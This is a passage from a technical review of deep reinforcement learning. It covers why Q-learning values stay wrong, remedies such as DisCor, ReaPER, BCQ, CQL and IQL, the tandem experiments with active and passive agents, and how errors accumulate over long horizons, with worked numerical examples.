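Kang's proof that on-policy data are safe covers linear value functions and one fixed policy, so it does not conflict with these results. Here the value function is nonlinear, and every change in the values can change the policy, which changes the weight on each state and action. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), an article based on Kumar and colleagues' work, describes an earlier experiment in which Q-learning did best with equal weight on all states and actions. In practice, an agent cannot weight them equally unless it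 has tried every action in every state at least once.

Kumar and colleagues also state a lower bound. It concerns binary trees with $2^H$ states in which a single action at a single leaf pays a reward. Even if the features can represent the optimal values almost exactly and every transition is available, they argue, on-policy Q-learning can need on the order of

$$\gamma^{-H}$$

complete refits. For a discount of 0.99 and $H = 1{,}000$, this is about 23,000. Kumar and colleagues' own figure is around a billion, because they also assume that the policy takes every action with a probability of at least 0.01, which contributes another factor of about 23,000. The bound is the same for replay buffers.

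These numbers have little bearing on practical problems. A tree with $H = 1{,}000$ has $2^{1000}$ states. A tree with 20 levels has about a million states, but $\gamma^{-H}$ is then only 1.2 at a discount of 0.99 and about 8 at 0.9. The proof also has a gap. It divides by the overall size of a matrix where a valid bound needs the smallest singular value, and the resulting inequality is false for an ordinary table. With a table, each complete refit carries the reward up one level whatever the weights are, so about $H$ refits are enough. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the problem than the theorem is.

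### Training on the most reliable targets

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, DisCor (short for distribution correction), keeps the agent's data and changes the weights. Ideally, a transition should count heavily if its current Bellman error is large and the update would bring its estimate close to the true value. The true value is unknown, so DisCor trains a second network, $\Delta$, to estimate how much error has accumulated at each pair:

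$$\Delta(s,a) \leftarrow |Q(s,a) - y| + \gamma\,\Delta(s',a'),$$

where $y$ is the bootstrapped target and $a'$ is the action that the target uses. The weight of a transition is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-\gamma\,\Delta(s',a')/\tau\big),$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\tau = 1$, a transition that ends the episode gets a weight of 1, because its target contains no estimate. A transition whose next pair has an estimated error of 2 gets a weight of 0.17. Learning therefore tends to start at the ends of episodes and work backward, like the leaves-first order on the tree.

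On MT10, a benchmark in which one policy must learn ten robot manipulation tasks, adding DisCor to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, raised the success rate by 50 percent. After 500,000 steps, the combination was making progress on seven of the ten tasks, compared with three for soft actor-critic alone. The gains were small on the usual simulated robot tasks because soft actor-critic already solved them easily.

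DisCor can't supply transitions that the agent never collected, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Also, $\Delta$ is a bootstrapped estimate, so it can be wrong at the same rarely visited pairs where $Q$ is wrong.

Many systems use the nearly opposite rule of prioritized experience replay (PER), which trains more often on transitions with large TD errors. This works well if a large TD error means the estimate is wrong, but the error may instead come from a wrong target. PER did poorly in Kumar and colleagues' manipulation experiments.

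*Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay* (Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer, 2025) combines the two ideas in a method called ReaPER, which multiplies the size of each transition's TD error by a reliability score. The score is 1 minus the share of the episode's total TD error that comes after that transition. If an episode has three transitions with absolute TD errors of 1, 1 and 2, their scores are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. PER in its simplest form would choose the last transition half the time, while ReaPER would choose it 73 percent of the time.

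On ten Atari games, ReaPER beat PER in eight and tied in two, and its median peak score was 23 percent higher. Both versions used the same agent, network and settings, so the gain is good evidence that unreliable targets still hold back Q-learning agents that collect their own data.

The theory behind ReaPER assumes that the error in a target is no larger than the sum of the TD errors later in the episode. Pleiss and colleagues say this tends to hold once the estimates have stabilised. The assumption fails in the corridor with the unopened door, where the later TD errors are all zero but the target for square 1 is still off by 0.99.

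### An active and a passive agent

Kumar and colleagues found it surprising that an agent's own data may not correct its values. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied what happens when the data come from another agent in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who coupled the movements of two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed normal visual abilities.

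In the reinforcement learning version, which Ostrovski and colleagues call tandem learning, an active agent plays an Atari game and learns from its replay buffer as usual. A passive agent with the same architecture trains on the same batches in the same order but never adds data. At the start, the agents differ only in their networks' random initial weights. Both use Double DQN, a variant of DQN in which one network selects the next action for the target and a copy that is updated less often estimates that action's value.

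Fujimoto and colleagues had earlier reported that passive agents do badly in this arrangement. Ostrovski and colleagues repeated the experiment on 57 Atari games, and the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy policies disagreed in more than 75 percent of states on average. This shows that the shared data did little to determine which action is best, though not every disagreement is a mistake, since several actions in an Atari game are often equally good.

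The two networks usually gave similar values to the actions that the active agent took, but they agreed less about the other actions, which were rare in the data. The active agent's network also makes mistakes about rare actions, but if it overrates one, the agent soon tries it and adds the result to the data. The passive agent overrates different actions, which the active agent has no reason to try, so the data contain few corrections for the passive agent's mistakes.

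A second version, the forked tandem, removes the difference in initial weights. Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent normally, then froze its policy and used it to generate data. A copy with identical weights continued to train on this data. The copy started with a good policy, and all its data came from that policy, yet its scores collapsed rapidly in all but the easiest games. When the copy instead trained on a frozen replay buffer containing data from many earlier policies, the collapse was similar but slower.

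### What remains without bootstrapping

The passive agent bootstraps from its own bad estimates, but this explains only a small part of the gap between the two agents. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by replacing the passive agent's targets with the active agent's. In the strictest variant, the active agent supplied both the choice of next action and its value, so both networks trained on the same inputs with the same labels. The passive agent still failed, except in easy games such as Pong.

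With its own targets, the passive agent overestimated values considerably, and in about 12 of the 57 games some of its estimates kept growing during training. In the games where Ostrovski and colleagues compared values, using the active agent's targets removed the overestimation relative to the active network, but the passive agent still scored poorly. They conclude that bootstrapping has an "amplifying, rather than causal role".

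A further experiment removed bootstrapping. In the forked tandem, the copy learned by regression on Monte Carlo returns from the frozen policy, which also involve no maximum over actions. The error on the frozen policy's data became small, but the greedy policy from the learned values collapsed as before. When the copy started from fresh random weights, its error also became small, but its scores never rose above those of random play.

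A network can have a small average error and still produce a useless policy, because the policy depends on comparisons between actions and most of the data are about one action. Suppose the frozen policy takes the best action in a state 97 percent of the time and each of three others 1 percent of the time. The best action is worth 10 and the others 9, because one poor move does little harm if good play follows. A network that estimates the four actions at 10, 9, 9 and 11 has an average absolute error of only 0.02 on the data. But the greedy policy takes the overestimated action every time it reaches this state. It may then reach states that the data hardly cover, where the network's estimates are even worse.

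Other tests by Ostrovski and colleagues support this explanation:

- When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent's scores came closer to the active agent's. Randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference.
- Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so it was not simply learning too slowly.
- When the passive agent trained only the last layer of its network and took the other layers from the active agent, it matched the active agent.
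- When it learned to copy the active network's values for all actions in each state, the gap shrank greatly and in some games disappeared.

Comparing the last result with the test that used the active agent's targets shows that the passive agent mainly lacked information about the actions that were rare in its data. Both tests used the same states and took their labels from the active agent, but the targets provided a label only for the recorded action, while copying provided one for every action.

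### How much of the agent's own data is enough

Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive agent play and mixed the resulting transitions into its training batches. On four games, the gap shrank substantially when these transitions made up 10 to 20 percent of the batches and disappeared at 50 percent.

*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result. Its two agents shared one replay buffer and trained on identical batches, and the passive agent played in 10 percent of the episodes. Averaged over 55 Atari games, the passive agent still scored clearly below the active one, so a small share of self-generated data evidently does not guarantee that a passive agent will catch up. This is compatible with the result from Ostrovski and colleagues, who needed more than 20 percent to close the gap completely and whose agents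 had separate buffers.

Lin and colleagues mainly studied groups of ten agents that explore separately and share all their data. Each agent contributes a tenth of the data, as the passive agent did in the paired experiment. Individually, these agents scored lower than an agent trained alone on the same amount of data, but higher than the passive agent. Lin and colleagues suggest that the data from ten different policies covered more states and actions, which made up for some of the harm of learning from other agents' data. A larger replay buffer narrowed the gap on two of four simulated robots but made little difference in most of the Atari games they tested.

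The same pattern appears in agents that learn a model of their environment. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared active and passive versions of DreamerV3, which trains its policy on trajectories predicted by a learned model. Across 31 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics, the passive versions generally did worse. In a maze, the median state on the active agent's final path appeared 650 times in the data, compared with 37 times for a passive agent that trained on the same batches in the same order. The passive agent had moved into parts of the maze where its model was unreliable, and its training had given it no signal of this.

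Errors in the model and errors in the policy both contributed to the gap between passive and active agents, in proportions that depended on the task. When Chen, Shi and colleagues gave passive agents the active agent's model, the gap nearly vanished on one task and remained large on another.

When the passive agent collected 10 percent of its data itself, at regular intervals, its scores generally recovered to the active agent's level. Another rule let it collect data only when its model did much worse on the agent's own recent trajectories than on the stored ones. This rule gave similar scores with an average of 5.67 percent self-collected data, but it also requires regular test runs in the environment.

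Passive agents could also do well without any data of their own. When the active agent collected data by seeking out situations where its model was uncertain, the passive agent generally matched or outperformed it. On hard tasks, though, pure exploration produced too much irrelevant data, and a mixture of exploration and ordinary play worked better. An agent's own data therefore seem to help mainly because they cover the states and actions that its policy leads to. Other data can help in the same way if they cover those states and actions.

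*MAD-TD* (2024) replaces a small fraction of each training batch with a learned model's predictions of what would happen if the current policy acted in the recorded states. These predictions provide information about the policy's new actions without the agent having to try them in the environment. The fraction has to stay small because the model makes mistakes too.

### Reconciling the two accounts of bootstrapping

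Kumar and colleagues attribute the lack of corrective feedback to bootstrapped targets, but Ostrovski and colleagues find that agents fail even without such targets. The two groups measured different things, so their findings disagree less than they seem to.

Ostrovski and colleagues mainly measured scores. Overrating one action in each of a few important states is enough to give an agent a bad score, and regression on returns can produce those errors, so a passive agent can act badly without bootstrapping. Bootstrapping also spreads errors from actions missing from the data to the targets for frequently recorded actions, as in the corridor example.

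The two groups also used different standards of success. In the tandem experiments, success meant matching the active agent. The passive agent did so when half of its training data was its own, but this doesn't show that either agent had accurate values. Kumar and colleagues compared their learner's values with the true optimal values and found persistent errors even when all the weight was on transitions from its own policy. An agent's own data include trials of the actions it overrates, but may not include enough visits to the states where the wrong targets originate. In the seven-state example, the agent tried the overrated branch and corrected the leaf's estimate, but updates at the root kept raising that estimate again.

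Two papers from 2026 give bootstrapping a larger role than the tandem experiments did. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a loop in Atari agents that starts with a genuine reward. The reward raises the estimate for an action, and the network generalises the increase to the same action in the next state. The maximum then selects that action for the target, which raises the first estimate again. If the agent replays a single transition over and over, the growth has a limit. In the simplest case, where the two estimates rise together, the estimate $q$ follows

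$$q \leftarrow r + \gamma q,$$

and approaches $r/(1-\gamma)$. For a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99 this is 100, even if the agent can earn the reward only once. The limit depends on how strongly the network generalises. In the Tsitsiklis-Van Roy example, the next state's estimate rises twice as fast as the current one's, and there is no limit.

*Endpoint Replay* (2026) examines small replay buffers that keep isolated transitions from long ago. The buffer may no longer hold a training example for the next state of such a transition, so that state's value estimate can drift as the network changes, making the targets that use it worse. The proposed method links stored samples into chains, so that each target covers several steps of real rewards and ends at a state that is also in the buffer. The method also bases targets more closely on recorded actions.

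In one test, an agent that had learned a good policy switched to a buffer of 1,000 samples, 900 of them old, and trained for another 50,000 steps. It had more accurate targets and lost less performance when it used linked samples than when it used either of two versions with isolated transitions. The remedy changes the length of the targets, the choice of next states and the treatment of actions together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

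## Robot control from a fixed dataset: constraints and pessimism

A robot that learns from another controller's logs can't try the actions it overrates. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) reports that a standard off-policy algorithm failed on simulated robots when trained on data from another agent, even when that agent used the same algorithm. In principle, off-policy algorithms such as DQN and Q-learning shouldn't be affected, because their targets don't depend on which policy chose the recorded actions.

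### Training on another agent's data

The algorithm was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which handles continuous actions such as joint forces. It trains a critic network to estimate Q and an actor network to output one action for each state. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate for its action, and the bootstrapped target uses the actor's action instead of maximizing Q over all actions.

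In each experiment one DDPG agent supplied the data, and a second agent with fresh random weights trained on them without acting.

| Setting | Data |
|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything an agent did in a million training steps with strong exploration noise |
| Concurrent | The growing buffer of an agent that trains at the same time |
| Imitation | A million transitions from a trained expert |

On the Hopper robot, the second agent did much worse than the data-collecting agent in all three settings. The gap was large in every trial of the concurrent setting, which the paired Atari experiments later repeated. The second agent's value estimates were unstable or diverged, while the data-collecting agent's stayed stable. This happened even with the final buffer, which held a wide variety of states and actions. When trained on expert data, the second agent soon switched to actions the expert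 never took, its value estimates rose rapidly, and it failed to learn.

DDPG can learn from another policy's data when the task is small. It learned to swing up a pendulum and to reach with a two-joint arm from only 5,000 steps of random behaviour, which were enough to cover the states and actions.

### How a small overestimate runs away

Expert data contain little besides the expert's own action in each state, so the critic has to extrapolate the values of other actions. Training moves the actor toward actions whose values the critic overestimates, and bootstrapping spreads those overestimates to the values of the recorded actions, as in the corridor example.

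Suppose a recorded action earns 1 per step forever and returns to the same state. With a discount of 0.99 it is worth 100. Now suppose the network always values some unseen action in that state a fraction $\delta$ higher than the recorded one, because the two estimates share weights and rise together. The recorded action's update is then

$$Q \leftarrow 1 + 0.99\,(1+\delta)\,Q.$$

If $\delta$ is half a percent, the estimate settles at 198. At 1 percent it settles at 10,000, and at 2 percent it grows without limit.

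A single state with three actions, each of which ends the episode, can illustrate how the three best-known remedies differ in handling an unseen action. In the dataset, 75 percent of the records are of action A, worth 5, and 25 percent are of action B, worth 7. Action C has no records, and the network estimates its value at 10. Ordinary Q-learning chooses C and passes the 10 back to earlier states.

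### Restricting the actions: BCQ

Fujimoto and colleagues' own remedy, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), takes the maximum only over actions that the data support. With a table, the target becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in D} Q(s',a'),$$

where $D$ is the dataset. In the example this excludes C, so the state is worth 7 and the agent takes B.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this rule converges to the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. That policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy from every recorded state. The proof requires deterministic transitions and at least one recorded action in every non-terminal state that a recorded transition leads to. If transitions are random, a few records can give the wrong probabilities, so the guarantee no longer holds.

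A robot almost never applies exactly the same joint forces twice, so BCQ needs a rule for which actions are similar enough to the data. It trains a generative network to reproduce the actions found in each state and draws ten candidates from it. A second network can shift each candidate by a limited amount, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest value. With one candidate and no shift, BCQ would amount to imitation, and with unlimited candidates and shifts it would become ordinary Q-learning. As Fujimoto and colleagues allowed larger shifts on expert data, performance fell clearly and the values became less stable.

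BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives the lower estimate 75 percent of the weight in the target, so estimates of 6 and 10 combine to 7. The two networks tend to disagree where data are thin, so this weighting favours actions that lead to familiar states.

BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy in all three settings, and in a fourth where the expert acted randomly 30 percent of the time and noisily the rest. Plain imitation beat BCQ only on the pure expert data. With slightly different settings, though, BCQ sometimes failed on the HalfCheetah robot. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar failures of standard algorithms on Atari data from a single behaviour policy, where a version of BCQ for discrete actions did best.

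### Lowering the values: CQL

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in the paper of that name, leaves every action available and changes the values instead. Its most common version minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_D}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big],$$

where $y$ is the bootstrapped target, $\pi_D$ gives each action's share of the records in a state, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The log-sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it lowers the highest estimates. The term after it raises the estimates of recorded actions.

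The penalty pushes an action's estimate down with a force of $\alpha\,(p(a) - \pi_D(a))$, where $p(a)$ is $e^{Q(s,a)}$ divided by the sum over all actions. A negative force pushes the estimate up. With estimates of 5, 7 and 10 and $\alpha = 1$, the force on C is 0.95. No record of C opposes it, so in a table C's estimate keeps falling, more and more slowly. (In a network, the shared weights limit the fall.) For a recorded action, the penalty and the squared error balance when

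$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\Big(\frac{p(a)}{\pi_D(a)} - 1\Big).$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this gives 5.43 for A and 5.72 for B. B still ranks higher, but A's estimate is now too high and B's is well below its true value of 7.

People often describe CQL's values as lower bounds, and A's estimate shows that this isn't true of each value separately. The bound applies to the average over the policy's own actions. A policy that follows the probabilities $p$ takes A 43 percent of the time and B 57 percent. Its estimated value is 5.59 and its true value 6.14. In general, the penalty lowers the policy's estimated value in a state by

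$$\alpha\Big(\sum_a \frac{p(a)^2}{\pi_D(a)} - 1\Big),$$

which is zero when the policy matches the data and positive otherwise. Kumar and colleagues prove that the average is a lower bound at every recorded state if the penalty targets the evaluated policy's actions and $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error. Their proof assumes that the data contain every action with some probability, so it does not cover C.

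A simpler version without the second term in the brackets gives a lower bound on every Q-value, but it is far more pessimistic. On a Hopper dataset from a mediocre policy, it predicted values 157 below the policy's actual return, compared with 7 below for standard CQL. Training two Q-networks and using the lower estimate, a common precaution against overestimation, gave predictions 26 trillion too high, and using twenty networks still gave predictions 885,000 too high.

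### Never asking about unseen actions: IQL

Both BCQ and CQL still evaluate actions that may not be in the data. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids this during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, fit a separate state value $V$ to the Q-values of recorded actions by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}|\;u^2\,\big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

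At $\tau = 0.5$ this is ordinary least squares and $V$ is the average. At $\tau = 0.9$, a recorded action valued above $V$ counts nine times as much as one valued the same amount below it, so $V$, which is called an expectile, moves toward the better actions. In the example, $V$ is 5.5 for $\tau = 0.5$, 6.5 for $\tau = 0.9$ and 6.94 for $\tau = 0.99$, and none of these values depends on the estimate for C. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches 7, the best recorded value, but the fitting problem becomes harder.

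IQL then fits $Q(s,a)$ to $r + \gamma V(s')$ by ordinary least squares. This separate step keeps lucky transitions from inflating an action's value. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to one worth 0. Ignoring the discount, the action is worth 1, but the 0.9 expectile of its outcomes is 5. IQL averages over the outcomes first and applies the expectile only to differences between actions.

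In robot data, nearly every state occurs only once, with one action, so an expectile over that state's own records would be meaningless. The network for $V$ effectively pools the actions from similar states, so IQL still depends on generalisation.

Choosing actions from the learned values also needs care. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a process with two states where the best policy takes action 1 in the first and action 0 in the second. With a discount of 0.9, a learner that generalises between the states gets the right values for both recorded pairs, 5.26 and 4.74. But it also assigns 5.26 to the unrecorded action 1 in the second state, so it takes that action and receives no reward. IQL avoids comparing recorded actions with unrecorded ones by imitating the recorded actions with weights of $\exp(\beta\,(Q - V))$. In the three-action example, the resulting policy takes B 71 percent of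 the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99 percent with $\beta = 3$.

The table shows the value each method would pass back to an earlier state that leads to this one with no reward, using a discount factor of 0.9.

| Method | Value of the state | Target one step earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 10 | 9.0 |
| BCQ | 7 | 6.3 |
| CQL, $\alpha = 1$ | 5.72 | 5.1 |
| IQL, $\tau = 0.9$ | 6.5 | 5.9 |

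Kostrikov and colleagues compared IQL with CQL on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On nine datasets of walking and running robots, the totals were nearly equal, 692 for IQL and 699 for CQL. On six mazes, where a four-legged robot has to combine parts of different recorded routes, IQL totalled 378 and CQL 304. A method that learned the behaviour policy's values and improved on them only once totalled 125. Like IQL, this method avoids unseen actions, so the difference between them comes from repeated bootstrapping, which can join a good start from one trajectory to a good finish from another.

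### What pessimism guarantees

The theory of pessimism uses a more explicit penalty than any of these methods. The algorithm in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) works backward from the last of $H$ steps. At each step, it estimates the Bellman update from the data, subtracts a margin $\Gamma(s,a)$ and chooses the action with the highest result. The margin must be large enough that, with high probability, it bounds the error in the estimated update at every state-action pair.

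The lowered estimate is then never above the true update and at most $2\Gamma$ below it. In the earlier inequality for the loss of a greedy policy, one term measures overestimation along the learned policy's path, and this term can no longer be positive. Only underestimation along the best policy's path remains, so

$$V^{*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

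The average is taken only along the best policy's path, so gaps elsewhere in the data do no harm. The same steps work for any other comparison policy. The learned policy therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well, even if nobody knows in advance which policy that is.

With a table, the margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of records. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) derives a loss of the order of

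$$\sqrt{H^3 S\, C^* / n}$$

for $S$ states and $n$ episodes, ignoring logarithms, where $C^*$ is the concentrability coefficient of an optimal policy alone. For larger problems, Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. If the data cover the best policy's path, the loss then shrinks as one over the square root of the number of episodes, and no algorithm can improve on their bound except by factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon. Linear transitions are a strong assumption, since they imply Bellman completeness. Without some such structure, coverage of the best policy may not be enough, as the constructed problems showed.

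Nobody knows how to compute a valid margin for a deep network, and practical methods only approximate the idea. CQL's penalty, for example, depends on an action's share of the records, not on how many records there are. With a million records, B's reward would be known almost exactly, yet CQL at $\alpha = 1$ would still value B at 5.72. Kumar and colleagues note that the $\alpha$ needed for a lower bound falls as data accumulate, so users should reduce $\alpha$ as the dataset grows.

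### The cost of avoiding the unknown

Avoiding C saves the agent from a bad mistake if C is worth 2, but gives up 2 in value every time if C is worth 9. The data and the learned policy are the same in both cases, as with the unopened door. Jin and colleagues' bound does not help with C, because its margin has to span the whole range of possible values.

Too strong a penalty can even lead CQL to reject a good action that is in the data. In the example, CQL values A and B equally, at 5.5, when $\alpha = 1.5$. At higher values of $\alpha$ it prefers A, which is more common in the data, although the records clearly show that B is better. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a related effect. On mixtures of random and expert data for two robots, CQL's scores fell as the random share rose. A larger random share makes the expert's actions rarer and so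 raises the penalty for choosing them, though having less expert data could also explain part of the fall.

### The case against built-in conservatism

Conservative methods protect against the worst environment consistent with the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) argues instead for a Bayesian approach, which aims to do well on average across the possible environments. An agent trained this way can test an unseen action after it is deployed.

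Their example is a bandit with two arms and 100 pulls. Arm 0 pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the data contain no pulls of arm 1. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always pulls arm 0 and earns about 50. A Bayesian agent with a memory tries arm 1 first and then commits to the better arm. If it needs ten trials to decide, it earns about 46 when arm 1 pays with probability 0.1, which is 4 less than the first agent, and about 90 when arm 1 pays with probability 0.9, which is 40 more.

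The argument assumes that bad trials do little harm and that the agent has enough steps left to benefit from what it learns. Neither is true for a robot that breaks on its first bad trial. The result also depends on what the agent believes about arm 1 before trying it. Ni and colleagues represent these beliefs by training many models on the same data, but the data contain no record of arm 1 to constrain the models' predictions for it.

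Their algorithm for robots, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment. For each simulated run it picks one model, and the policy remembers the run so far, so it can adapt to the model it is in. The learner trains on these runs together with the real data. A simulated run of $H$ steps gives the target

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H Q,$$

where the $\hat r$ are predicted rewards and $Q$ is the estimate at the end of the run. At a discount of 0.99, the factor on that last estimate is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. Long runs therefore replace most of the bootstrapping with predicted rewards, which can be more accurate if the models generalise well.

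Model errors also accumulate over long runs, so NEUBAY stops a run when the models disagree more than they do on any recorded pair. Runs often lasted hundreds of steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the disagreement threshold to a level that 90 percent of recorded pairs stay below, runs stopped much earlier, and the average score on twelve D4RL walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Value estimates were then far above actual performance, much as in the 2018 experiments.

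| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robot hand (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL mazes (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The last two rows compare NEUBAY only with conservative methods that also learn a model. NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, with a statistically significant lead on 3. Removing conservatism worked worst where the data had the largest gaps. NEUBAY was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage, compared with 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage.

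Ni and colleagues also tested restoring an uncertainty penalty. A small penalty barely changed the average score on the twelve D4RL datasets, and the strongest lowered it to 57.4. On one Hopper dataset, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Removing the policy's memory lowered the D4RL average to 75.8 but slightly raised the NeoRL average, from 64.7 to 66.8, so adapting during use can't explain much of the performance on NeoRL.

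For each dataset, Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings by testing policies in the real environment. This is common practice in offline benchmarks, including for the methods they compared against, but someone who has only a dataset can't do it.

### Methods in use in 2026

IQL is still a standard method to teach. Both *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Rawat's 2026 survey explain it as the way to improve on the data without taking a maximum over unsupported actions. Researchers still compare new methods with CQL and IQL, but BCQ is not on the long list of methods that Ni and colleagues use for comparison. The highest scores now come mostly from newer methods that combine a learned model with some form of conservatism. VIPO, one of these methods, averages 83.6 on the twelve D4RL walking and running datasets, compared with 61.6 for CQL. These comparisons show which methods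 researchers use as baselines, and companies may run different ones on working robots.

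## A billion transitions with ample coverage: errors that grow with the horizon

The remedies for fixed datasets guard against state-action pairs missing from the data. If such gaps were the only problem, a large and varied enough dataset would make them unnecessary. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated robots with up to a billion transitions per task, a thousand times the usual amount. The standard methods still fell far short.

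### A test with good coverage

In each of the four tasks, the agent has to get from a starting state to a goal state, and the reward shows only whether it has arrived. In one task, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. Two are puzzles with 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the last, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. Scripted controllers produced the data by moving random cubes to random places, pressing random buttons or walking to random points. The scripts did not use the test goals.

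Park and colleagues tried to remove the other likely causes of failure. They gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and left out some test goals that might have required generalizing beyond the data. To check coverage, they trained the same methods on data from the same scripts with only two cubes or 16 buttons, and the methods generally did well.

They compared IQL with three other methods. SAC+BC is soft actor-critic with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. Contrastive RL (CRL) learns how likely an action is to lead to a goal, without bootstrapping. The third is plain imitation. None of the four solved all the tasks, and on the eight cubes all of them scored zero at every dataset size. More data often made no difference. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC succeeded in 17 percent of attempts after training on a million transitions and 16 percent after a billion.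 The agent usually reached one of the test's five goals and never reached the other four.

Larger networks were not enough either. With 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, SAC+BC took eight days to train and improved on some tasks but did not master them. Park and colleagues also tried Transformers, ten value networks instead of two, weight penalties, lower learning rates and five times as much training. Some of these changes helped in the maze, but none helped on every task. Residual training, which changes the target as well as the estimate, gave no useful performance.

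### The combination lock

To find out what goes wrong, Park and colleagues built an environment called the combination lock, whose optimal values are known exactly. It is a chain of $H$ states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of $-1$ until the agent reaches the end, and there is no discount, so a state's true value is minus the number of steps left. The right action varies at random from state to state, so the network has to memorize it for each of the $H$ states.

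One learner was a DQN with ordinary one-step targets, trained equally often on all $2H$ state-action pairs, so no pair was missing or rare. The other learner used the same network but trained on 64-step runs, adding up the 64 recorded rewards before bootstrapping.

As $H$ rose from 256 to 4,096, the one-step learner's success rate fell faster than the other learner's. The two learners had similar TD errors, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and these value errors grew with distance from the end of the chain. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

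The success rates probably make the 64-step learner look better than it is. Half of its runs consist of 64 wrong actions, so its target for a wrong action includes 63 further mistakes and is 63 too low. In the first state of the longest chain, the true values of the two actions differ by only 1 out of about 4,096, and exaggerating that difference makes the right action easier to pick. But this bias cannot explain the one-step learner's value errors, because its data contain no such runs.

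### How small errors add up

By the identity from earlier, the value error at a state-action pair equals the discounted sum of the Bellman errors from there onward. The combination lock has no discount, so its value errors are plain sums. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) works out how fast the sum grows. If the Bellman errors average zero and are nearly uncorrelated, they partly cancel, and the typical value error grows with the square root of the number of backups. If they all have the same sign, the value error grows in proportion to the number of backups. The table shows the error at the start of the chain when each backup has a Bellman error of about 0.1.

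| | 256 steps | 4,096 steps | 4,096 steps, 64 per backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 1.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Same sign | 25.6 | 409.6 | 6.4 |

The training loss is 0.01 in every case, so it gives no warning.

If the values were stored in a table and updated enough times, every Bellman error would go to zero and none would accumulate. With a neural network, errors remain because the network fits its targets only approximately, training stops after a finite time, and the target network lags behind. These errors can easily have the same sign. Xu and colleagues give the example of a task with only negative rewards, where something such as a weight penalty shrinks all values toward zero. Every backup then adds a small error in the same direction.

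Discounting limits the sum to about one effective horizon. Park and colleagues used a discount of 0.999 for the robots, so errors of 0.1 with the same sign could still add up to 100. This growth is much slower than the doubling at every level in the constructed hub process, but it can happen without any gap in the data.

### Fewer backups and shorter plans

The direct remedy is a multi-step return, which uses $n$ recorded rewards before the first estimate:

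$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n Q(s_{t+n},a'),$$

where $a'$ is the current policy's action. Park and colleagues set $n$ to 25 for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks.

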